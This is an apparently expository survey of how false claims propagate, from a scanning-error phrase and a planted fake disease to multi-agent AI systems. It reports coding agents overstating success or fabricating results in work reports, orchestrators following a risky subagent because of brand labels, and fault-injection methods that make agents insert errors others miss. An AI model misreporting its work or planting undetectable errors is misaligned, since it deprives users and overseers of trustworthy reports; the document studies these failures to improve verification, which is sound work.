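Nearly two dozen articles used the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" or a close variant, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. The standard laboratory technique is scanning electron microscopy. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for fraudulent papers, tentatively traced the phrase to a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so a program that read straight across the page would join the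 words. Magazinov suggested that an AI model had picked up the phrase and that a network of fraudsters had then plagiarised the model's text.

This account is plausible but unproven. A Russian chemist had flagged the phrase in a published paper by November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT cannot have written that paper. An earlier model could have written it, or its authors could have copied the phrase from someone else.

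Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in their Conversation article *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, also trace the phrase to a fault in AI training data. They call it a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce. Removing it would be difficult, they write, because many developers do not disclose exactly what their models learned from, and a filter for the phrase would also delete texts that explain the error.

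The phrase probably began as a scanning error, and publishers handled it in different ways. Springer Nature retracted one paper that contained it, among other problems, and MDPI corrected it to "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier defended it, and the editor-in-chief of one of its journals accepted it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the sample in that paper was cellulose made by bacteria.

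The phrase is so odd that anyone can find copies of it by searching. A false but ordinary number could spread just as far without anyone being able to identify the copies, so the known cases are probably the ones that were easy to spot.

Researchers can avoid uncertainty about a false claim's origin by planting the claim themselves. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* describes a team that made up a disease called bixonimania and, in early 2024, published two blog posts and two preprints about it. The preprints' lead author had a name that translates as "lying loser". According to the magazine, chatbots then began presenting the disease as real. Osmanovic Thunström, who worked on the experiment, had not expected preprints to carry so much weight. The preprint server has since removed both papers. A magazine report is weaker evidence than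 the audits of references, but the origin of bixonimania is much clearer than the origin of the microscopy phrase, because nobody had written about the disease before the team did.

### From people to agents

The same double-counting calculation applies to agents, so three agents that repeat the same message count as one report. A claim's origin can also be lost. Defense HUMINT forwarded Curveball's statements without establishing how he knew them, and a subagent's final message can likewise pass a claim to its parent agent without showing where the claim came from.

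But agents can complete such a loop much faster. The Brazilian aardvark took about two years to reach the British newspapers, and Curveball's reports took almost three to reach the Estimate. In the Village, a false claim could enter several agents' notes within days. A sceptic therefore has less time to challenge the claim before other work depends on it.

Copies between agents can also be more exact. The newspapers wrote their own sentences about the aardvark, whereas an agent can save another agent's message to its memory word for word. In principle this makes the copying easier to detect, since software can quickly find identical passages. A match is a reason to check where a claim came from, but it does not prove copying, because two agents that each looked up the same table would also report the same number. An agent that shortens its notes may also reword a copied claim so much that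 no match is left.

The greatest difference is in the records. The CIA asked for transcripts of Curveball's questioning in January 2003, and three days later its officers abroad were still trying to get them. The commission also found that the US agencies had no electronic means of tracking which papers relied on which sources, so when a source turned out to be false, they could not easily tell which other papers to correct. The software that runs an agent can record every tool call and message, with the time of each. In the bus example, the log would show whether the researcher had ever reached the vehicle registry. A later section describes systems that attach such records to claims.

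A log is useful only if someone checks it. Wikipedia keeps a public history of every edit, so the unsourced edit that introduced the name "Brazilian aardvark" in July 2008 was visible from the first day. The newspapers could have checked that history in 2010, but by then the name looked like common knowledge and they had no obvious reason to.

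## Work reports that other agents accept unchecked

Agents usually finish a task by writing a report of what they did, and the next person or agent often reads only that report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 such reports with the logs and found false or unsupported claims in 37% of the reports.

A receiver may accept such a claim because it has no way to check it, or because nobody has told it to check. It may also rely on a cue, such as a confident tone or a trusted name, even when it has better evidence. Access to the logs solves only the first problem, so the others need different remedies.

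### False claims alongside real work

Yang and colleagues took their reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents. They call a claim *unfaithful* if it is false or unsupported and concerns the agent's own actions or results. The term covers ordinary mistakes as well as fabricated results. For example, one agent added four to-do files to six existing ones, miscounted, and reported that the number of pending to-dos had gone from 6 to 14, even though it had the directory listing, which showed ten.

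To measure how common such claims are, the researchers drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. 435 of these reports fitted the study. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records before it, and another verified the result. A claim counted as unfaithful only if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond the record in some identifiable way. The lack of a test was not enough by itself.

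Of the 162 reports with unfaithful claims, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. However, the detector's reported precision and recall imply that only about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful. All the sessions came from developers who chose to publish their logs, so the rates inside companies may differ.

The researchers also classified a separate set of 339 unfaithful claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of these claims, the agent overstated how far the task had succeeded. Others misreported an observation (13.3%), gave an unfounded technical explanation (12.4%) or attached real evidence to the wrong thing (8.3%). A few claims fell into more than one group.

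Many of these claims appeared beside genuine work. In one case, a user wanted an agent to update a particular pull request, which is a proposal to add changes to a project. The agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded its work to the wrong repository, so the pull request had not changed. A receiver looking for signs of careful work would still have found the merge and the passing tests.

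### A healthy service without the fix

In another case, an agent wrote a fix for a live service, uploaded it to the code repository, and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The agent had a deployment result that listed the service as healthy, but the result was for an older commit (a saved version of the code). Later checks showed that the old version was still running and the new one had not started.

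The agent had uploaded a fix, and the service was healthy. But nobody had observed the fixed version running, so the claim that it was running counts as a fabricated result. This claim is similar to the revenue total that an agent gave for "all rows" after reading only half of them.

Suppose a second agent takes over with only this report. It might close the bug. If users kept complaining, it might look for another bug, because according to the report the fix is already live. Repeating the health check would probably not help, since the old version would pass again. The agent would have to compare the commit in the check result with the commit that contains the fix, which it can do only if the report or the log includes both.

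An orchestrator that receives only a subagent's final message is in the same position. Yang and colleagues show that the reports agents rely on often contain unfaithful claims. They do not show how often another agent acts on such a claim, and they leave the question of whether these claims spread to later agents for future work.

Some evidence suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check their work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service runs for "false success", where an agent claims to have completed a task but the system's records show otherwise. In airline and retail tasks, only the agent could change the records, and 45% to 48% of failed runs ended in false success. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, the figure was 3%. Telecom was the only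 domain where the customer could do this, and it had only 15 false successes, so something else about telecom tasks may explain the difference.

### What happened when users objected

In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, a user noticed the problem. Dealing with it took a median of three further user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. About 40% of the users' messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions. Some of this dissatisfaction may have come from the failing software itself rather than from what the report claimed about it.

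One user rebuilt the program, tried it on fresh data and told the agent that it was still broken. In an automated pipeline, another agent would have to do this checking.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. The agent inaccurately reported its own work in 22.6% of these episodes. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, although the rate of all episodes fell.

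Most conversations did not show whether the problem was solved. Where they did, the agent fixed it after an objection in 91.5% of episodes and corrected itself in 3%. The gap is partly due to the study leaving out errors that agents corrected before a developer objected. Even so, the figures suggest that the person reading the report does much of the checking in ordinary coding work.

### A forecast with nothing behind it

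An agent that can check the work it receives may still not do so. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 forecast the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and compared five ways of organising the work. In the pipeline version, one stage did research, the next analysed it and the last gave a probability. The researchers had switched off web search, so the agents had little information beyond each market's details and price history.

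One question was whether the Bills, an American football team, would win a game by more than 7.5 points. The market put the chance at about 50%, and four of the five versions answered 50%. The pipeline answered 25%, but the Bills won by more than 7.5 points. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov explain that the early stages had produced "a polite gloss on no real evidence", which the last stage turned into a definite forecast.

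The researchers scored forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and lower scores are better. The pipeline scored (1 − 0.25)² = 0.5625 on this question, and the other versions scored (1 − 0.50)² = 0.25. The problem is that the agents apparently had no evidence to justify moving away from 0.50. The outcome alone does not prove the pipeline wrong, since an event with a 25% chance happens one time in four.

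The last stage had the same tools as the first, so it could have looked up the price history itself, but the design included no step for questioning earlier work. The researchers class the case as inadequate output checking, a category in the MAST taxonomy that the next section describes. They did not vary the instructions for each stage, so we don't know whether telling the last stage to reject empty analysis would have been enough.

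The researchers singled out this question and two others because the five versions disagreed most on them. Across all 100 questions, the pipeline had the best average Brier score, 0.153, against 0.159 to 0.181 for the other versions. These differences are inconclusive with so few questions, but they don't suggest that unchecked handoffs generally made the forecasts worse.

### Confident wording as a cue

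Telling a model to check work does not guarantee that it will check well. Advani asked five language models to read logs of the customer-service runs and judge whether the agent had completed the task. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.64. Giving the judges a checklist of things to verify or the full task specification did not raise any of them above 0.64.

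The judges also rated honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it could not do what the customer wanted. They judged these more likely to have failed than the false successes, even though the agent had failed in both. An agent that admitted failing would therefore have looked worse to them than one that falsely claimed success.

Advani concludes that the judges took confident language as a sign of completion. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing the agent's closing message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.576 to 0.640.

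The judges in that study were mostly older models, such as GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues gave a much newer one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, their coding reports and the records behind them, and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. They then built FaithDetector, which guides the same model through the types of error they had identified and makes it compare each claim with the records. FaithDetector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of those it flagged were correctly identified.

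One of FaithDetector's false alarms concerned a report that installing some software had created a particular file. The file had not existed before, and the installation had succeeded, so the human annotators accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never confirmed that the file was there. The tasks differ too much from Advani's for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that current models can check reports fairly well when they have the records and go through the claims one at a time.

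### Names in place of evidence

An orchestrator may also judge a response by who appears to have written it. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators four labelled subagents. Depending on the task, the label showed the subagent's model, whether that model was top-tier or cheaper, or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's model family. The labels could be true, altered or hidden. One subagent had a goal that put the user at risk. The other three worked in the user's interest, so evidence against the risky one could emerge.

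The orchestrators obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and in 74.6% with reversed labels. Reversing the labels had much less effect on which response they finally followed, as the share of tasks in which the risky subagent's response governed the action rose from 18.1% to 25.3%.

Even after contrary evidence had arrived, the orchestrators adopted the risky response in 58.0% of tasks when the model names were true and in 69.9% when the researchers had swapped them. This increase of about 12 percentage points is the most direct measure of how much the names outweighed the evidence.

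The models behind the labels may have contributed to some of these shifts. Each of the 30 risk scenarios had 63 tasks, exactly enough to cover every combination of seven label settings, three risky goals and three rules for how many subagents to consult. That left no tasks for varying the mix of models separately, and in the paired examples that Mao and colleagues print, the mix changes with the label. A language model also scored the runs, though it agreed reasonably well with experts on a sample of 96.

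Across 16 combinations of orchestrator and harness, the orchestrator acted on the risky response in an average of 72.0% of the runs where another subagent had contradicted that response. This figure includes runs where the labels were true or hidden, so misleading labels cannot explain all of it. Even when the orchestrator consulted all four subagents, it received no evidence against any response in 48.8% of tasks.

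Mao and colleagues tested remedies with one orchestrator model, MiniMax-M3, in three harnesses. Hiding the labels that identify which model wrote each response improved 20 of 24 measurements, but slightly increased end-of-task harm in two of the harnesses. Proving to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine, which doesn't show that the responses are correct, increased end-of-task harm in all three.

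### What checking costs

There is a good case for trusting subagents by default. An orchestrator that repeats all of its subagents' work saves neither effort nor context space by delegating. Most of the claims that Yang and colleagues examined were also accurate.

Lighter checks can also add a lot of time. When Mao and colleagues required a check before any action, the average time per task rose from 153 to 341 seconds in one harness. The score for missed risks fell from 24.9 to 13.4, but the score for final harm fell only from 17.6 to 17.3. In another harness, the orchestrator was shown a safer response in only 20% of tasks, so it usually had nothing to check against, and the required check made six of the eight measures worse.

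Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely the claim is to be false, how often the check would catch a false claim, and how much time an uncaught error would waste later. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being false, a check catches 80% of false claims, and an uncaught error wastes an hour of work. The check saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes on average, so it is worth taking a few seconds to compare two commit numbers, but not repeating a half-hour task. If the error would waste ten hours, the average saving is 48 minutes, and even repeating the task is worthwhile.

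Yang and colleagues likewise recommend putting the most effort into checking claims that decide what people accept, deploy or build on. They also advise checking routinely, not only when a report looks suspicious, because many false claims appear alongside real work and don't look suspicious.

When there are too many reports to examine, a filter that takes little compute can help choose which ones to check. Advani trained a simple classifier on the words in the customer-service logs. It flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs and caught 72% of the false successes, but half of its flags were false alarms.

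Advani contrasts this with 13% for the best language-model judge, but the comparison is unfair. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. Flagging a tenth of the judge's runs could therefore have caught at most about 22% of the false successes. The classifier still led by 0.83 to 0.64 on AUROC, which does not depend on these proportions. Its AUROC fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or vice versa, so it would need labelled examples from each new kind of work.

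A filter only helps the receiver choose which claims to check. To decide whether a claim is true, the receiver needs to know which version the agent tested, under what conditions, and what it left untested. In one case from Yang and colleagues, a plugin passed a test with a simulated client in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that it "should start normally". The plugin hung when the user next tried it. The researchers suggest that the report should have given the test result and said that the agent had not checked startup in the real program.

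Penalising only false claims could encourage agents to report less. One agent reported that it had updated seven places in a program, but one of them, a chart button, still lacked the change. If the agent had withdrawn the whole report, the receiver would also have lost the accurate information about the other six. A useful correction would identify the button as the one place not updated.

The check also has to come early enough. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks when contrary evidence arrived and the orchestrator changed course before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it changed course after that action.

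## What failure taxonomies record: MAST and its successors

To learn how often teams of agents miss false results, researchers need to describe failures in the same terms across many systems. A *failure taxonomy* gives them a fixed list of failures to look for. Much of the later work builds on MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025).

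### How researchers built MAST

Cemri and colleagues began with 150 *traces*, the full logs of what the agents in a run wrote and did. The traces came from five systems for programming and maths tasks and averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Six experts read them without a prepared list of failures, wrote down what went wrong and compared notes until further traces showed no new kinds of failure. This took each expert more than 20 hours.

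Three annotators then tested the definitions. In each of three rounds, they labelled five traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the wording. By the end, their agreement had reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is high, but it comes from a small number of traces, labelled by people who had spent about ten hours resolving their disagreements. Outsiders who had only the written definitions might agree less.

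Experts could not read every trace this closely, so OpenAI's o1 language model labelled most of the rest. With labelled examples in its prompt, o1 matched the human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that people marked. The final dataset has 1,642 traces from seven systems.

MAST sorts failures into 14 *modes* in three categories:

| Category | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Share |
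|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues (44.2%) | 1.1 Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| | 1.3 Step repetition | An agent repeats finished work | 15.7% |
| | 1.4 Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent context | 2.8% |
| | 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
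| Inter-agent misalignment (32.4%) | 2.1 Conversation reset | The dialogue starts again without reason | 2.2% |
| | 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete data | 6.8% |
| | 2.3 Task derailment | Agents drift away from the goal | 7.4% |
| | 2.4 Information withholding | An agent keeps back something others need | 0.85% |
| | 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another told it | 1.9% |
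| | 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action contradicts its reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | 3.1 Premature termination | The work ends too early | 6.2% |
| | 3.2 No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| | 3.3 Incorrect verification | A check fails to validate the result correctly | 9.1% |

Cemri and colleagues call these shares the prevalence of each mode. But the shares add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all labelled failures, not of traces. Because a trace can contain several failures, a mode can affect a much larger share of traces than of labels. In 400 runs with open-weight models, for example, "no or incomplete verification" made up 10% of the labels but appeared in 47% of the runs.

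### How a fabricated result could get through

Four of the modes describe ways a fabricated result could pass through a team. One is *no or incomplete verification*. ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by agents, produced a chess program that compiled but failed when run, because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess. The unfounded football forecast from Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's pipeline is another example.

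In *incorrect verification*, an agent checks the work but approves something it should have rejected. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team building a file-transfer tool. The reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and for checks on incomplete files. The tester instead wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and these were accepted as correct in the next review.

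*Premature termination* can end a run before the evidence against a false claim comes up. A *reasoning-action mismatch* can produce the false claim itself. The agent that logged "Dose found: None" and then reported a dose of Xarelto would fit this category.

Together these modes account for 36.7% of the labels, but that figure doesn't estimate how often fabricated results get through. The chess program had ordinary bugs and no invented data, and the label for a missing check applies whether or not there was anything false to find. The documentation for MAST's software includes a sample trace in which one agent asks for the sum of 1 + 1, another answers 3, and the first thanks it. MAST has a mode for the first agent's missing check but none for the second agent's invented answer.

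Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that some failures come from hallucination, but they chose to focus on failures that better system design could prevent. MAST therefore does not measure how often agents invent results or how often other agents adopt them.

A missing check also does no harm when the work is correct. In ChatDev, verification was missing or incomplete in 10% of successful runs and 10% of failed ones. In MetaGPT, another simulated software company, this was more common in successful runs. The percentages are consistent with only about 30 runs of each system, so some represent a single run.

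### Changing the design of the team

Cemri and colleagues redesigned two systems to see whether they would fail less often. In ChatDev, a junior agent sometimes ended a discussion before the agent playing the chief executive had agreed. New prompts gave senior agents the final say, and the share of successful programs rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. In another version, the agents kept revising until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review, up to a maximum number of rounds. That version succeeded on 40.6%. With only 32 tasks, these gains are three and five more programs than the original produced. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the original already scored 89.6% and the looping version scored 91.5%.

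The other system paired a student agent with an assistant that could run Python code, and attempted 200 maths exercises. With GPT-4, a prompt that demanded a written verification raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%. Dividing the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier gave 85.5%, which was not a significant gain. With GPT-4o, each change raised accuracy from about 84% to about 89%.

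Adding a verifier may help little if its checks are shallow. Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers checked only whether code compiled or contained leftover to-do comments, despite being prompted to check thoroughly. An invented number in the right format would pass such checks.

None of these experiments counted fabricated results. They also used models that are old by current standards: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and some earlier or smaller ones. MAST's rates are therefore best read as historical, but its list of failures is still in use. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*, applied the list to agents that handle IT incidents.

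### Failures in chains and stars

Liu and colleagues used 851 of MAST's traces to test whether different topologies fail in different ways. In chains, agents withheld information or ignored each other's input more often than the overall rates would predict. In stars, all three verification failures were more common than expected. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hub's standard for finished work gradually drifts from that of its subagents. If so, an orchestrator would be a poor last check on a false report.

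However, each system in the MAST data has its own design, so an apparent difference between topologies may be a difference between systems. There are 165 star traces, the same number as in one batch of MAST runs, which all used the Magentic-One system on a single benchmark. Liu and colleagues also created 408 traces in which every topology ran on the same software. They report similar patterns in these traces, but only in qualitative terms.

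They then tested whether information about the topology helps a model diagnose failures. They measured this with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed failures and false alarms, and gives each failure mode equal weight. With the added information, a small model, gpt-mini, improved from 0.173 to 0.350, while the larger GPT-5.4 improved only from 0.372 to 0.399. That information included how often each failure had occurred with that topology in 400 earlier traces. The small model may therefore have gained more from these base rates than from information about how the agents were connected.

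Even the best of these scores is low. Because o1 produced most of MAST's labels, some of the disagreement may come from errors in the labels rather than in the diagnoses.

Researchers also give the same MAST codes different meanings. Liu and colleagues describe mode 2.1 as a violation of an agent's role, but in MAST it is a conversation reset. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use 2.4 for agents that interpret the same target differently, whereas in MAST it means withholding information. So rates from different papers may not be comparable, even when the codes match.

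### Errors in debates that end well

MAST describes whole systems, including their prompts and stopping rules. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues focused more narrowly on debates, in which agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They ran 7,300 tasks with open-weight models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B, and used language models to classify the errors in 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer.

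The taxonomy has six broad categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. One debate can count in several categories. Of the failed debates, 94.9% contained a recovery failure and 83.4% contained a consensus failure.

The first of these figures is less striking than it looks, because a debate that goes wrong and stays wrong has necessarily failed to recover. A comparison with 500 debates that ended correctly is more informative. The annotating model was not given the outcomes of these 500 debates.

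| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

A fabricated result would probably count as an error in the use of tools or evidence, a much broader category. Errors in this category were as common in debates that succeeded as in those that failed. The groups differed mainly in what the agents did afterwards, which supports treating the origin of a false result and its adoption as separate questions. One weakness of the comparison is that a model that reads a whole debate can often detect that the answer is wrong, and may then be more likely to report a wrong framing.

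Letting agents retrieve documents had the largest effect of any design choice, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Pitre and colleagues did not study agents that work together mainly through files, memory or tools, as those in AI Village often do.

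### The misplaced walls

The agents in a debate usually work on the same question, so each can form its own view. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 32 kinds of puzzle that one agent could usually solve alone if it saw everything. They then split the information in each puzzle between two copies of the same model, which had to solve it by exchanging messages. The *collaboration tax* is the single agent's score minus the pair's score. The weakest models' scores fell by about half in pairs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs on one of the three families of puzzle.

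In one run, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to agree on a route from (0,0) to (6,6) across a street map of 7 × 7 squares. Agent 1's map showed one-way streets but no walls, so it relied on Agent 2 for the walls. Agent 2 sent a "combined map" listing eight walls before Agent 1 had shared anything that could be placed on a grid.

Agent 2 had swapped the rows and columns. Its own grid had a wall at (3,1), which it reported as (1,3), and one at (2,4), which it reported as (4,2). The swap put six of the eight walls in the wrong place. The walls at (1,1) and (3,3) were right only because their row and column numbers are the same.

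Agent 1 corrected some coordinates in its next message but never questioned the list of walls. It checked the proposed route step by step against the same list, so the route passed. The agents therefore agreed on a route based on a list that included six nonexistent walls and omitted six real ones.

These walls, which Sun and colleagues call fabricated, are closer to an ordinary mistake, since Agent 2 had seen real walls and misread their positions. But Agent 1 could not tell a misread wall from an invented one, and working out the route again would not have exposed the error. Agent 1 would have had to ask for the original grid, perhaps row by row.

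Sun and colleagues looked for four habits in each conversation: basing claims on information that one of the agents has, asking the partner for missing facts, combining both views before deciding, and recalculating the answer before accepting it. At least two habits were missing in 67% of the failed runs. The street-map run failed even though only the first was missing.

They conclude that once an agent invents a value, no later stage can recover. This conclusion is plausible for these puzzles, where a fact may be visible to only one of the agents, but it is too strong as a general rule. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, errors with evidence were as common when the group reached the right answer as when it reached a wrong one. Four human experts also agreed only moderately on which claims lacked a basis, with a kappa of about 0.40.

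Adding four instructions to the prompt, one for each habit, closed 38% (±14 points) of the gap between single agents and pairs. That fell to 10% without the instruction to recalculate, and to 28% without the instruction about the basis of claims, though the second drop is within the margin of error. These results come from artificial puzzles with two agents, and larger teams on real work may behave differently.

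### Finding the agent and step at fault

A taxonomy names the kind of failure but does not identify where it began. Finding the agent and step responsible is called *failure attribution*. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, define the *decisive error* as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. If no single correction would have been enough, the decisive error is the step whose correction would have helped most. In the bus example, it is the researcher's invented figure of 1,240, not the growth rate that the analyst correctly calculated from it.

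*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains the two usual scores. *Step accuracy* is the share of cases in which a method picks the right step. *Agent accuracy* is the share in which the chosen step belongs to the right agent, which is easier to achieve because an agent may write many messages in one run. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), direct screening by a language model identified the right agent in 53% of one set of long runs but the right step in only 19%.

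Many studies test their methods on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs with the decisive error marked in each. Wang and colleagues' method, DCFA, first has a language model list suspicious steps and map which steps depend on which. It then follows these links forwards and backwards from the step most likely to be at fault, while a model estimates how correcting each step would have changed the outcome.

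Averaged across six models, DCFA found the exact step in 45% of the short runs (about 9 steps each) and 21% of the long ones (about 52). Giving a model the whole trace and asking it for the step succeeded in 21% of the short runs and 4% of the long ones. DCFA's best result on the long runs was 14 of 58 (24%), with GPT-5. None of the six models is newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, so current models may do better. But DCFA also receives the correct answer to the task, which someone investigating a real failure may not have.

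In one of the long runs, a team of agents had to find the missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 8, a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators, and at step 9 the orchestrator passed them on without checking them. At step 12, an assistant agent made up a solution from this partial information, which led to the answer "k" instead of the correct answer, a backtick.

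DCFA identified step 12 as the decisive error because it estimated that correcting step 8 or step 9 would not have fully solved the problem. A model made this estimate, and nobody reran the task with complete definitions. Wang and colleagues argue that a team can look up missing information later, whereas invented information is hard to verify and tends to persist. They also warn that their method may have trouble attributing errors caused by a model's own hallucinations.

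*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to the count that MAST lacks. It traces 95 failed runs, many of them from Who&When, back to where they went wrong. Of the runs by CaptainAgent, one of the two Who&When systems, 39% involved a fabrication. Across both systems, a fabrication took a median of 5 steps to produce a visible symptom (25 runs), compared with 8.5 for a misread observation (10 runs). Most often, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, and the team then acted on it.

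All 95 runs failed, so the study cannot show how many fabricated results other agents caught in time. In 26 of them, a second, independent fault contributed to the failure, so blaming one step would give an incomplete account.

*ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its makers produced each one by adding a single controlled error to a successful run, so they know exactly which agent and step caused the failure. They kept only the runs that failed as a result, which leaves out every case in which the agents recovered. An experiment that measures how often false results survive has to count those recoveries as well.

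## Faulty agents and team structure

Studies seem to conflict on which team structure best withstands errors. In one experiment using *fault injection*, the deliberate insertion of errors into a working system, hierarchical teams (those with one agent above the others) lost the least performance. Researchers at Google and MIT reported that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately but only 4.4-fold under a central coordinator. But when another group damaged the messages between agents, hierarchical teams completed 3.2% of their tasks, compared with 53.0% for flat teams.

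Part of the disagreement is over what "hierarchical" means. In one experiment, a hierarchical team could be a judge choosing between two rival answers, while in another it was a supervisor with a single worker.

### One faulty agent in a team

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent in each team unreliable without telling the others. One of their two methods, *AutoTransform*, uses a language model to rewrite the agent's role description. The model identifies the agent's task, lists mistakes that other agents would be unlikely to notice, and adds them to the role, so that the agent still seems to be doing its job.

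*AutoInject* alters an agent's messages on their way to the other agents, without changing the agent itself. A language model replaces some of the lines or sentences with wrong ones, by default a fifth of them in every message. This controls the error rate much better than transforming the agent does. Transformed agents that were told to put errors in 20% of their lines of code put them in an average of 1.56%.

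The experiment covered six existing systems: two chains, two flat teams and two hierarchical teams. One chain runs from an analyst to a coder to a tester. The flat teams are meshes, though one, Camel, has only two members. Of the hierarchical teams, MAD has two debaters and a judge, and AgentVerse has four agents, including a planner, a solver and a critic. The tasks were programming, trick questions in arithmetic, translation and judging chatbot answers, each scored from 0 to 100.

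On average, a faulty agent lowered scores by 23.7 points in chains, 10.5 in flat teams and 5.5 in hierarchical teams. The abstract gives these drops as percentages, but they are differences between scores. The worst case was a chain running on GPT-4o with a transformed agent, where the average score fell from 67.2 to 30.1. Under the same conditions, the average for hierarchical teams fell from 67.8 to 60.8.

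Huang and colleagues explain that the agent at the top of a hierarchy sees several versions of the answer from agents doing the same subtask, while a tester at the end of a chain sees only the coder's version. The next section describes an experiment in which Xie and colleagues watched a planted claim advance through chains step by step.

The comparison is limited because only two systems represent each structure. One of the chains and one of the flat teams could only write code, so on the other three tasks a single system represents each of these structures. The researchers therefore also built a star and a mesh of four agents each and tested both on the arithmetic questions with GPT-3.5. The star's score fell from 36 to 30 with AutoTransform and to 28 with AutoInject, while the mesh's fell from 28 to 20 and 16. There were only 50 questions, so the star lost three or four correct answers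 and the mesh lost four or six. The mesh's larger loss fits the main result, but a difference of one or two questions is weak evidence for it.

The hierarchical teams also lost the least with Llama 3.1 70B. The order of the others was less stable, since the flat teams lost more (40.2 points) than the chains (35.1) with AutoInject. Huang and colleagues published their first version in 2024, and all of these models are now old, so the sizes of the losses are mainly of historical interest.

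### Which errors the others noticed

The Self-collaboration chain runs its code through a compiler. Syntax errors barely lowered its score, from 76.2 to 75.6, but errors that left the code valid and made it do the wrong thing lowered the score to 40.9. A fabricated result is more like the second kind of error, because it usually has the right form and only its content is wrong.

Obvious errors sometimes helped. In one run, an agent noticed a line that AutoInject had corrupted and asked for a correction. Its partner then also fixed an older, unmentioned bug. MAD's score for judging chatbot answers rose by up to 12.1% when the researchers added errors. They suggest that a large error can get agents out of a repetitive discussion.

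One example comes close to a fabricated result. A function was supposed to return "true" when a bank balance fell below zero, but it returned "false". Another agent spotted the bug when the code had no comments, but replied that the code looked good when the faulty line was falsely marked as corrected in a comment. According to Huang and colleagues, such a comment could mislead all six systems.

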